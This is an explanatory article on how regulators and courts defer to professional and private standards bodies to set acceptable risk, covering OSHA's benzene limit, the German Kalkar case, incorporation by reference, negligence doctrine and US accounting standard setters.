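# When regulators defer to professional standards bodies to define acceptable risk

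## What does it mean to let a profession decide how much risk is acceptable?

When governments regulate a dangerous activity, they often let experts decide how safe it has to be. Legislators and agencies refer to a standard written by a private group of experts, or to the judgment of a qualified professional, and inspectors and courts then enforce that standard or judgment. Accountants, actuaries and engineers fill this role. A standard setter is a body, usually private, that writes such rules. A regulator or court defers when it accepts the answer of a standard setter or a professional in place of its own. Legislators who want to regulate advanced AI systems are now considering the same arrangement, but most of the experience with it comes from older fields, such as factory air quality.

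Benzene is an industrial chemical that can damage the organs that form blood. In 1969 the American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA), a private society of specialists in workplace hazards, produced a voluntary standard that set a limit of 10 parts per million (ppm) of air, averaged over eight hours. The standard was titled "Acceptable Concentrations of Benzene", according to Coglianese and Scheffler's teaching materials for American law schools. In 1970 Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and gave it two years in which it could turn existing standards into law without the usual round of public comment. OSHA used this power to adopt AIHA's limit in 1971, as the two professors recount in The Regulatory Review. Employers who exceeded 10 ppm were then breaking federal law, although the government had never consulted the public about the limit.

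OSHA tried to cut the limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm in 1978, but the oil industry's trade association sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. According to the plurality opinion, OSHA had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk to health. The hygienists' figure had therefore become the default, and the burden of proof lay on anyone who wanted a lower limit. OSHA did not get a lasting 1 ppm limit until 1987. The justices were also unclear about whose figure it was. Justice John Paul Stevens credited it to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which oversees standard setters but writes no standards, and never mentioned AIHA.

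### Estimating a risk and tolerating it

Acceptable risk is the level of remaining risk that a rule or a decision-maker treats as tolerable. Under a limit of 10 ppm, for example, an employer does not have to reduce workers' exposure any further once it is at 9 ppm, even though that level may still be harmful.

Anyone who sets such a level makes two decisions that are easily confused. One is an estimate of how many workers will fall ill at 10 ppm. That question has a factual answer, though the estimate can be badly wrong. Engineers usually express the estimate as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, which is the definition of risk in *Risk and uncertainty* (Oxford University Press). On that measure, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of killing one person equals a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a thousand, since both come to 0.001 expected deaths a year.

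The other decision is whether to tolerate that much illness, which is a judgment about who bears harm for whose benefit. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a person who stands to earn a fortune from something dangerous. Taking the risk themselves and imposing it on someone else need not be equally acceptable, even if the expected harm is the same.

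A court case over vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, led the US Environmental Protection Agency to look for an acceptable level of risk. It surveyed the levels that other institutions used and concluded that no fixed level would suit every case, because it also mattered whether people chose the risk, whether the damage was reversible, whether anyone compensated them, and what the alternatives were. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, drew the lesson that people accept courses of action that carry risks, such as overtaking a slow car, rather than the risks themselves. The paper proposed that a technology's risk is acceptable to society only if the benefits outweigh the risks "for every member of society". This is far stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, under which a landfill can pass if small gains across a whole city add up to more than the large losses of the people living next to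 it.

Few technologies would fully pass Fischhoff's test, and he allows for practical compromises. The test is mainly useful for showing what a numerical limit leaves out. Suppose a rule caps the risk of death at a factory's boundary at one in a million. The same limit applies to a worker who chose a cheap house by the gate and to a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory was built.

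Some expert bodies themselves distinguish between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. Most of OSHA's exposure limits come from a 1968 list by another private group, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). Its values mark concentrations at which it believes "nearly all workers" can spend a working life without ill effects. ACGIH considers only health and, as OSHA explains, does not want anyone to adopt the values as legal standards without also analysing costs, technical feasibility and the available controls. But to set a single value that protects "nearly all" workers, the committee also had to decide how many could fall outside the protection. Engineers make a similar decision when they require a beam to be stronger than its expected load by a fixed margin. The margin covers gaps in knowledge and also reflects how much failure the engineers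 will accept. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* concludes that such rules often make it difficult to separate assessing a risk from managing it.

### Who writes the rules

It matters a good deal what kind of body publishes the figure for acceptable risk. Four kinds recur, and people often call all of them "the industry" or "the experts".

A professional standards body writes rules that bind the members of a profession wherever they work. In an industry technical committee, people from firms in a field agree on a text. One example is the task force of TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, whose guide to IT security law (Bartels, Barth and colleagues, 2023) is discussed below. A self-regulatory organisation writes and enforces rules for the firms that fund it, usually under the oversight of a government agency. The agency itself is the fourth kind of body.

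| Body | Who sits on it | Whom it binds | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional standards body (e.g. the US Actuarial Standards Board) | Experienced members of the profession | Individual professionals | Mostly the profession, through dues |
| Industry technical committee (e.g. TeleTrusT's task force) | Staff of firms in the field, with some lawyers, consultants and testers | Nobody, until a law, regulator or contract adopts the text | Mostly the employers, who lend their staff |
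| Self-regulatory organisation (e.g. FINRA, for US stockbrokers) | Full-time staff under a board of industry and public members | Member firms | Member firms, through fees |
| Government agency (e.g. OSHA) | Civil servants under political appointees | Everyone in its jurisdiction | Taxpayers |

The distinction between professional bodies and technical committees isn't always clear in practice. AIHA is a society of professionals, but it acted more like a technical committee when it set its benzene standard, which covered the air employers should provide rather than how hygienists should do their jobs. The practical difference is that a profession can discipline members who ignore its rules, while a technical committee has no comparable power. An actuary who signs off on a reckless calculation can face discipline, and so has a reason to resist a client who asks for one.

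The people who write a profession's standards may also work for companies with a stake in them. The contributors to TeleTrusT's guide include staff of CrowdStrike, which sells software for detecting attacks on computers, and the guide has a chapter on that kind of software. This doesn't necessarily make the chapter wrong, and standards bodies have safeguards, though they run these themselves. TeleTrusT's guide names no products, and outside experts or members score each contribution anonymously. A panel can also reject a contribution. ANSI expects the standards bodies it accredits to include a balance of interests.

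### Three yardsticks from a German reactor case

How much of the decision legislators hand over depends on the wording they choose. The best-known analysis of such wording comes from a dispute over a nuclear plant in Germany. In December 1972 authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of existing science and technology. An administrative court doubted that parliament could leave a matter this serious to such a vague phrase. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act and ranked three phrases that a legislature might use.

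Suppose a waterworks must keep intruders out of its control system. If the law requires the *generally accepted rules of technology*, the operator must do what most practitioners accept and what has proved reliable in use. A strong password would probably be enough. The drawback, which the judges recognized, is that such rules lag behind the technology.

If the law requires the *state of the art*, the operator must match the most effective method available on the market, regardless of what most operators do. Bartels and colleagues list multi-factor authentication as a state-of-the-art method, so the operator now needs, for example, a password plus a one-time code from a physical token.

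The *state of science and technology* is the strictest of the three. It includes the latest research, whether or not anyone sells a product based on it. If researchers had shown that a new login method was safer, the waterworks would have to take that finding into account even if no working plant had ever tried the method. And if the research shows that a precaution is needed but nobody can yet build it, then logically the plant does not get its licence. German legislators chose this standard for reactors.

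A method moves down the scale as it ages. It starts in research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, joins the accepted rules as it spreads, and drops out once experts stop trusting it. An operator's duty can therefore grow without a change to the statute. The judges saw this as an advantage and thought rigid rules would be a step backwards "at the expense of safety".

The choice of legal test also changes how far a regulator can rely on the profession. Under the "accepted rules" test, the regulator only has to find out what most practitioners think, and German law presumes, unless someone shows otherwise, that published technical standards reflect that opinion. Under the stricter "state of the art" test, majority opinion doesn't settle the question. Judges and officials have to enter into the technicians' own disputes, as Schmitz points out in *Conceptualising the Legal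 Notion of 'State of the Art'*. So although the majority has less influence under this test, the regulator probably needs expert help more.

Experts who help interpret "state of the art" may read the phrase in a way that suits them. For the constitutional court, a method could be state of the art without practical confirmation. Bartels and colleagues include among their criteria that a product "must have been tested successfully in practice", which brings the test closer to the accepted rules. There is a decent argument for caution about untried security products, and German emissions law also gives special weight to methods with a record of successful operation. Still, the industry's committee made this choice. Schmitz warns that industry associations have an interest in getting approval for what they already regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art. German law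 lets operators of critical infrastructure propose security standards for their own sector, and the federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, approves them. When the water sector got its standard approved in 2017, even Bartels and colleagues found it unclear what criteria the sector or the BSI had used.

### Why regulators defer, and the objection

The obvious reason for regulators to defer to a profession is its expertise, since most of the people who know what benzene does to bone marrow, or how intruders get into a waterworks, do not work for the government. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops where speakers from government and industry explained how OSHA makes rules. The speakers stressed that the agency does not aim for novelty in its standards and relies heavily on bodies that have already reached a consensus.

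Another reason is speed. A new OSHA rule passes through seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years, according to the same speakers. The BSI says German legislators cite the state of the art and leave out the technical detail because technology develops faster than legislation. Deferring also saves money. By 2016 US federal regulations had made more than 24,000 voluntary standards binding, on matters from toys to nuclear plants, and an agency that wrote and maintained all of those itself would need a much larger staff. Finally, firms are more likely to accept a rule that their own people helped to write. The oil industry took OSHA to court over the 1 ppm limit the agency had chosen, but not over the 10 ppm limit it had borrowed. This is thin evidence, since it is only one case and the looser limit was also cheaper.

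Borrowing standards let OSHA set limits quickly in 1971, but it has since been unable to update most of them. ACGIH kept revising its own list. EHS Today's *OSHA Acknowledges That Its Chemical Exposure Limits Don't Protect Workers* reported that the legal limit for the solvent toluene was 200 ppm when ACGIH recommended 20. OSHA now advises employers to consider the newer figures, but it can enforce only its own. Some of the borrowed standards had also been meant as advice and were too vague to enforce.

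The basic objection to deference is that experts, however quick or competent, can claim authority over the estimate of a risk but have no mandate to decide how much of it other people must tolerate. Fischhoff adds that they are poorly placed even to guess what the public would want, because they meet the public irregularly and lead different lives. Lives can depend on that decision. "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result," Justice Stevens remarked at oral argument over benzene, and the law review note *Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case* opens with his remark.

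Defenders of deference reply that the legislature can set the goal and leave the method to experts. The Kalkar judgment is the classic statement of this division of labour. The judges held that only parliament could decide whether Germany would use nuclear power, because the decision affected citizens' lives so deeply. Parliament had decided to use it, and had required that the probability of an accident be as low as possible, and lower still the greater the possible harm. The executive could do the rest, since it was better equipped to assess risks and keep adjusting the precautions. If unforeseen dangers emerged, parliament might have to reconsider its decision.

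This reply is good as far as it goes, but its defenders tend to overlook the judges' concession that no one can rule out every accident, and that the Act left the executive to determine what kind of residual risk, and how much of it, the public would have to live with. Parliament therefore delegated much of the decision about which risks to tolerate, as well as the method. In Kalkar, that decision went to a licensing authority whose superiors answer to an elected parliament and whose permits a neighbouring farmer could challenge in court. A private committee is not accountable in either of these ways unless the law makes it so.

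## How does a private standard or a professional's judgment gain legal force?

A private standard binds nobody when a committee first publishes it. American employers could ignore the hygienists' benzene limit in 1970, but by the end of 1971 OSHA had adopted it and they had to comply. Adoption is one of five common ways a private standard or a professional's judgment gains legal force. A law can also recognise a standard setter by name, presume that products following a standard are lawful, require a licensed professional's signature, or give a defence to firms that followed a standard (a "safe harbour"). Courts can also give a standard some legal force without any such law when they decide whether somebody was negligent.

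| Route | What the law refers to | What a firm gains by complying | What it risks by not complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | One edition of one document | It has met the regulation | Fines and other penalties |
| Statutory recognition | A named body, including its later work | It has met the law, as the body currently reads it | The same penalties |
| Presumption of conformity | A standard on an official list | Authorities assume the product is lawful until someone shows otherwise | It must prove safety another way, often through an outside tester |
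| Licensed signature | A qualified person's judgment | A permit | No permit |
| Safe harbour | One or more standards | A defence in court | It has no such defence, but has broken no rule |

### Incorporation by reference

When a US federal agency incorporates a standard by reference, it cites the document in a regulation but does not reprint the publisher's text. The cited material then "has the force and effect of law", according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Federal Register Document Drafting Handbook*. Congress allowed the practice to limit the length of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules, and of the code that collects those rules.

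The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) sets out the procedure an agency must follow to adopt a standard. The agency must summarise the standard in its proposed rule and explain how people can get a copy. It then writes to the Director of the Office at least 20 working days before submitting the final rule, and deposits a copy of the standard. The final rule must give the standard's title, date, edition and publisher, and must make clear that the standard is a requirement. The Director checks all this but not the standard's quality, so only the adopting agency has to judge whether the standard is safe enough. When the Office last overhauled the procedure, in *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), it called itself "a procedural agency" with no expertise in the subjects that other agencies regulate.

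The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires US federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical". An agency head must send the White House budget office an explanation only if the agency uses a different standard, which puts pressure on agencies to adopt consensus standards. The Act treats standards as a means to policy goals that the agencies choose themselves, which is roughly the division of labour in the Kalkar judgment.

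A firm meets the regulation by following the incorporated standard. If it doesn't, it can face penalties and may also lose a later lawsuit almost automatically, because many US states treat an unexcused breach of a safety rule as negligence in itself. In such a lawsuit, compliance is only evidence of care, and a jury can still find that a careful firm would have done more.

Federal rules forbid an agency from adopting "the latest edition" of a standard, so it must name a specific edition. If the standard setter revises the text, the old edition remains the law until the agency amends its regulation.

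*Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* (Bremer 2013) defends the ban on automatic updates. People need to know what the law is on a given day, and automatic updates would take away the public's chance to comment on changes. They might also hand the agency's power to a private body, whereas an agency that adopts a fixed text has seen what it is adopting. Bremer's most practical argument is that the next edition of a good standard may not be good, so the agency should judge each version. The ban can delay protection. With automatic updates, workers would have had the hygienists' stricter limit for toluene much sooner. But automatic updates would also let a committee loosen a limit without anyone in government agreeing to it.

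As a result, many of the standards that carry legal force are old. One commenter told the Office that two-thirds of incorporated standards dated from 1995 or earlier. From 1979 to 1982, the Office tried reapproving every standard each year, but it gave up because the reviews were impractical.

Agencies have found partial remedies for outdated standards, which Bremer collected in interviews. The Coast Guard can approve equipment built to a newer edition if the manufacturer shows that it works at least as well. OSHA can treat some departures from an outdated standard as too minor to punish. Both remedies help firms that want to use the newer standard, but they cannot make a reluctant firm do so. The federal energy regulator instead tries to shape the new text by sending staff to meetings of the body that writes business standards for gas and electricity markets, where they can ask for changes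 before the text is final.

### Recognising a standard setter

Legislators can avoid tying a law to one edition of a private standard by also giving legal force to the standard setter's later revisions. ASTM International, a private body that publishes thousands of technical standards, writes the main American standard for toy safety. In 2008 Congress made that standard mandatory and provided for revisions. A revision becomes law 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the Commission objects within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety.

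If the Commission does nothing, the new edition takes effect, whereas under ordinary incorporation the old text stays in force until the agency acts. Toymakers must therefore follow ASTM's revisions as well as government rules, since a toy that fails the current edition is illegal to sell. In a related arrangement, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognise accounting principles that a private board sets.

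Recognition makes it easier to keep rules current, but it requires more from the agency, which can review a revision in ninety days only if it has staff who already follow the subject. Otherwise, the committee's revisions will pass without proper review.

### The European presumption of conformity

European Union (EU) law often leaves standards formally voluntary. Legislators write broad "essential requirements", such as that a toy must not endanger children's health. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then asks one of three recognised standards organisations to work out the details. If the Commission is satisfied with the finished standard, it lists it in the EU's official journal. Authorities must then presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the requirements it covers. The presumption is rebuttable, so inspectors can still act against a dangerous product. Member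 states can also object to the standard itself.

A manufacturer may ignore the standard and prove safety in some other way, but this usually costs more, so most firms have a good reason to follow it. Under the EU's 2009 toy directive, for example, a company could check its own design if it fully applied the listed standards, but otherwise had to pay an independent laboratory to examine the toy.

One commenter urged the Office of the Federal Register to move toward the European model, so that incorporated standards would merely show one acceptable way to comply with obligations spelled out in public law. The Office answered that it had no power to change how the United States develops standards. American agencies can come close to this model by mentioning standards in non-binding guidance, which is also easier to update. Bremer advises against this because an agency may struggle to punish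 a firm that ignores the guidance, and if firms feel they have to obey it, the agency has in effect made a rule without consulting the public.

### The licensed signature and the safe harbour

No standard covers every joint in every building. American states therefore require a licensed professional engineer to sign and seal the structural drawings for most large buildings, and the local building department will not issue a permit without the seal. Officials may check the drawings against the building code, but they seldom redo the engineer's calculations, so they defer to the engineer's judgment as well as to written standards.

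In exchange, the engineer is personally responsible. In 1981 two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel fell and killed 114 people, after a change to the supporting rods roughly doubled the load on a connection. The engineers argued that they had relied on the steel fabricator to design that connection. Missouri's authorities replied that engineers who seal drawings cannot pass on the responsibility, and revoked the licences of the two engineers in charge.

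A safe harbour is the least coercive of the five routes because it rewards firms that follow a standard without punishing those that don't. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business has a defence against certain lawsuits over stolen data if it had a written security programme that "reasonably" conformed to one of several listed frameworks, some from government and others from private bodies. A business without such a programme does not violate the law, but it must rely on the ordinary defences. Courts still have to decide what counts as reasonable conformity.

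A safe harbour can be close to mandatory in practice. Another commenter told the Office of the Federal Register that when a regulation obliges an agency to accept one method of compliance, nearly everyone will use that method. The Office agreed that this was a concern but thought it fell outside its rules. If the standard is weak, a safe harbour can also protect a company that knows of a danger the standard does not cover.

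### Custom and the professional standard of care

Many disputes about safety reach the courts as negligence claims. The injured person has to show that the defendant took less care than the law required (the "standard of care") and that this caused the harm. If no statute sets that standard, defendants usually argue that they did what everyone else in their field does.

For ordinary firms, having followed industry custom helps but does not settle the case. In March 1928 the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale struck off New Jersey and two barges sank. Other tugs had heard the storm warnings by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. In 1932 the federal appeals judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable, even though only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with receivers. He wrote that "a whole calling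 may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what is required.

In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand wrote the test as a formula. A defendant is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < P × L. P × L is the engineers' measure of risk. Courts rarely do the calculation, but the formula shows why custom cannot be decisive. Tug owners pay for the radios, while much of the loss falls on the people whose cargo sinks, so owners may well settle on a custom of spending too little on precautions.

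Courts treat professionals more favourably. John Bolam, a psychiatric patient in London, broke his pelvis during electroconvulsive therapy in 1954. His doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant, and the staff had barely held him down. Doctors disagreed about both precautions, partly because relaxants carried a small risk of death. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. English courts later applied the test to other professions, and most American courts also judge professionals by the customary practice of their field.

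One defence of this difference is that jurors can understand a radio but not the risks of a muscle relaxant. Another is that professionals owe duties to the people they treat or advise, and their colleagues can discipline them, so their customs should reflect more than their own costs. The second argument is weaker, because professions can lag just as tug owners did.

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors negligent even though they had followed their profession's usual practice. Barbara Helling lost much of her vision to glaucoma, a disease that usually comes with high pressure in the eye. Her doctors had treated her for years without testing the pressure, because the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, of whom about one in 25,000 had the disease. The judges cited the *T.J. Hooper* case and thought the profession should have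 been testing these patients, because the test was cheap and harmless.

The judges in *Helling* considered the cost of testing one patient for glaucoma. Doctors would have to test about 25,000 people under 40 to find one case, and follow up every false alarm. The profession's rule that routine testing was unnecessary at that age may have been reasonable on those numbers, but the judges never did that calculation. Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that tied the standard of care back to the profession, although the court later read the statute narrowly. Few courts elsewhere followed *Helling*.

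The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set a milder limit in the English case *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), in which a two-year-old boy suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend him. It held that expert opinion protects a doctor only if it has a logical basis, which means the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. The court expected judges to reject expert opinion only rarely, and it did not reject it in this case.

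In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that the medical profession's practice does not determine which risks patients should be told about. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention it, and other doctors testified that they would not have done so either. The baby suffered severe brain damage. The court held that patients are entitled to know about any risk that a reasonable person in their position would consider significant. Doctors still have authority to judge how likely a harm is and how to treat it, but the patient has the legal right to decide whether to accept the risk.

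Compliance with a profession's written rules is not a complete defence either. In the American case *United States v. Simon* (1969), the president of a vending machine company had been taking its money through an affiliated firm to pay for his own stock trading, and the affiliate could not repay its debt of about $3.5 million. The company's three auditors knew much of this, but their footnote to its accounts concealed how bad the position was. Eight expert accountants testified that the footnote did not depart from professional standards. The trial judge told the jury that such evidence could be very persuasive but was not conclusive, and that the main question was whether the accounts fairly presented the company's position. The jury convicted the auditors of fraud.

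Judge Henry Friendly, who upheld the convictions on appeal, reasoned that accounting rules cover the usual case, in which accountants have no reason to suspect dishonest managers, and that these auditors did have a reason. *Simon* was a criminal case about deliberate deception, so it does not mean that careful accountants who follow the rules are routinely at risk. But Friendly's reasoning applies well beyond accounting, because people write standards with ordinary conditions in mind. A professional who knows that conditions are not ordinary cannot rely on a standard in the same way.

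### One injury under three legal rules

Suppose an intruder breaks into a waterworks' control system and raises the dose of a caustic chemical, and the water burns a customer. A simple alarm on the dosing pump, costing $2,000 a year, would have prevented the injury. Without the alarm, the chance of such an accident is one in 1,000 each year and the average loss is $5 million, so the expected loss is $5,000 a year. Hardly any waterworks has the alarm, and the industry's standard doesn't mention it.

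If the court treats custom as evidence, the operator can point out that almost nobody fits the alarm. The customer can reply that $2,000 is less than $5,000 and that the whole industry has lagged. The customer has a good chance of winning, as in *T.J. Hooper*.

If the court applies the professional standard, the operator needs credible experts to testify that responsible engineers would leave the alarm out. With that testimony, the customer probably loses. The customer's best chance is to persuade the judge that the experts never weighed the cost of the alarm against the risk, which *Bolitho* requires them to do. Courts are more likely to apply the professional standard to the engineer who designed the system than to the company that runs it, so the same accident can lead to two lawsuits under different rules.

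Suppose a statute presumes that an operator took reasonable care if it followed the industry's standard. Once the operator shows that it did, the customer has to rebut the presumption. This may change little, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove a lack of care. If ordinary evidence is enough to rebut the presumption, the customer can use the same $2,000 and $5,000 figures and may still win.

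The presumption matters much more if the statute demands unusually strong evidence or limits what the customer can argue. Texas, for example, presumes that manufacturers are not liable for a product's design if it met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question. An injured person can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld information from the government. How far a law defers to a standard setter therefore depends more on the terms of rebuttal than on the use of the word "presumption", including in proposals such as the one California legislators considered for AI developers and dropped.

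### Public access to standards that have become law

People need to be able to read a rule to follow or criticise it. Standard setters usually hold the copyright in their texts and sell copies. In 2012 ASTM charged $71 for its toy standard, although it let an association of small toymakers offer it to members for less than $10. People who did not want to pay could ask to inspect an incorporated standard at the agency or at the Office of the Federal Register in Washington.

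In 2012 petitioners asked the Office of the Federal Register to approve only standards that anyone could read online for free. One commenter compared the fees for reading standards to a poll tax. The Office refused because it thought agencies might then lose access to private standards and have to write their own. Bremer reports that ASTM earned about $35 million of its $54 million in revenue from publications in 2010, and only about $2 million from membership fees. Low membership fees let more people join its committees. If ASTM made its standards free and replaced the lost sales with contributions from industry, its committees might become less independent.

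Courts have since begun to favor public access to standards that become law. Peter Veeck, a website owner, paid $72 for a private building code that two small Texas towns had adopted as law, and posted it online. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that the code's publisher could not use copyright to stop people from copying it as the law of those towns. The judges treated federal regulations that only refer to outside standards as a different case, so the ruling did not affect most incorporated standards.

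In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled on a non-profit that had posted hundreds of standards from ASTM and two other bodies. The judges left the copyrights in place but held that posting standards incorporated into law, without commercial purpose, was fair use, an exception to copyright. Bremer had doubted ten years earlier that fair use could make full texts available in this way. The judges also noted that the non-profit had been posting standards for 15 years, yet the publishers could not show that it had harmed their market, and ASTM's sales had grown. This weakens the case for charging readers, although sales might fall if free copies became easier to find and use.

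The same non-profit won a similar case in Europe. With an Irish group, it had asked the European Commission for four listed standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission had refused, to protect the publishers' commercial interests. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-588/21 P that these standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest required the Commission to release them. The judges did not decide whether standards can be copyrighted.

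### How much power can Congress give a private body?

The US Constitution also limits who may make binding rules. In 1935 Congress let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, and more than half of its miners, jointly set maximum working hours for the entire industry. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave some firms power over their competitors. Congress then passed a law under which coal producers only proposed minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, change or reject. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

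The legal test is therefore whether a public official makes the final decision. This can be hard to apply when a body is partly public. A 2008 law gave the passenger railway Amtrak and a federal agency joint power to write performance standards that affected freight railways, with an arbitrator to break any deadlock. An appeals court held in 2013 that Amtrak was private and the scheme unconstitutional. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose. The appeals court then struck the scheme down again, partly because Amtrak was regulating its rivals in its own interest. In 2018 it accepted the scheme without the arbitrator, since Amtrak could no longer impose a standard over the agency's objection.

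The latest Supreme Court decision, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private company projects the fund's needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the projections to set what telecoms firms must pay. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the justices found it enough that the figures could not take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". The agency can apparently give that approval by inaction, since FCC rules treat the company's figures as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days.

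The constitutional test is whether officials can reject a private standard, and it matters little whether they ever do. Most uses of private standards are therefore safe from challenge, but the test offers little protection against an agency that approves everything it receives.

The law on private enforcement is less settled. In 2020 Congress let a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). After its 2025 ruling, the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider their decisions about this law, and one appeals court upheld it again. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, kept its earlier view in June. It accepts the Authority's rulemaking because the FTC can now change the rules, but objects that the Authority can investigate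 and punish people without the FTC's prior approval. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) shows that Oklahoma and others have asked the Supreme Court to take up the issue. The answer matters most for self-regulatory organisations, which punish their members, and much less for committees that only write standards.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the agencies that oversee private bodies

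If a private body's rules depend on an agency's approval, it also matters who controls the agency. Congress had protected the leaders of many agencies from political pressure by letting the president dismiss them only for serious failings. President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners in March 2025 without claiming any such failing, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June, the Supreme Court voted six to three to end the FTC's protection and overrule a 1935 decision that had upheld it.

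The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone who uses it. An agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against private parties or sues them for the government. The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the justices upheld its governors' protection from removal the same day on historical grounds.

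Several of the affected agencies oversee private standard setters or rely on their work. The FTC supervises the horseracing authority, the SEC oversees accounting standards and stockbrokers' self-regulation, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can veto changes to the toy standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has made the engineers' boiler code binding on power plants. OSHA is unaffected because it belongs to the Department of Labor and its head never had such protection.

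In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that the ruling would upset agencies such as the SEC, which Congress had designed to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The majority answered that independent agencies had never been free of politics and had only become more dependent on Congress, and that voters should know whom to blame when an agency uses its power badly. This addresses the complaint that nobody elected the experts, but it offers little to people who valued these agencies because a new president could not quickly change the agencies' views on technical questions.

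A president still cannot rewrite an incorporated standard by dismissing a few commissioners. The agency would have to propose a new rule, take public comment and defend its reasons in court, and *Slaughter* did not change those procedures. Stopping enforcement of a standard, or withholding approval from the next one, is much quicker.

The private bodies themselves may be better protected. The majority noted that Congress has chartered organisations with no governmental power, such as the Boy Scouts and a society of florists. A committee that only writes and publishes standards probably belongs with them, so a president could not dismiss its members. But under *Consumers' Research*, the committee's new rules cannot bind anyone until an agency accepts them, and the president can now probably dismiss the people who run that agency.

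## How do accounting standard setters work, and who checks them?

In the United States, the SEC accepts or rejects accounting rules written by private standard setters. It has relied on these bodies for most of its history, and Congress rebuilt the system in 2002 after a series of frauds. Some people have since proposed parts of the system as a model for overseeing AI, according to *Financial Assurance* (2024), by the US telecoms agency NTIA.

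The system covers three jobs. The first is to write the rules that companies follow when they report their profits and debts. The second is to write the rules for auditors, the outside accountants who check those reports. The third is to inspect the auditors. Distinguishing these jobs helps when examining a scandal, because a company may have followed a bad accounting rule, or it may have broken a good one while its auditor ignored the violation.

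The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes accounting rules for American companies, and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes them for most other countries. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the auditing rules for companies whose shares trade on US markets and inspects the firms that audit them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the accountants' professional association, still writes the rules for auditing other American companies.

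| Body | Who appoints its members | Who pays | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASB (US accounting rules) | Trustees of a private foundation, after hearing the SEC's views | Listed companies, through a compulsory fee | The SEC |
| IASB (international accounting rules) | Trustees of a private foundation, whom a board of public authorities approves | Governments, companies and audit firms, through levies and donations | Each country, or the EU, for its own companies |
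| PCAOB (US audit rules and inspections) | The SEC | Listed companies and stockbrokers, through a compulsory fee, and audit firms, through smaller ones | The SEC |

### From donations to a compulsory fee

The securities laws of the 1930s gave the SEC the power to write accounting rules itself, but it left most of the work to accountants. Until 1973 their professional association appointed the committee that wrote the rules, and the members kept their regular jobs while they served. FASB, which had seven full-time members, then replaced that committee. In December 1973 the SEC announced that it would treat FASB's standards as authoritative unless it decided otherwise.

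Arthur Andersen, one of the largest audit firms, petitioned the SEC in 1976 and then sued, objecting that the SEC was giving its rulemaking power to a private body. The Financial Accounting Foundation (1976), FASB's parent, complained that many people saw this as questioning whether FASB should set standards at all. Andersen's challenge failed, but FASB's authority still rested on an SEC announcement rather than a statute.

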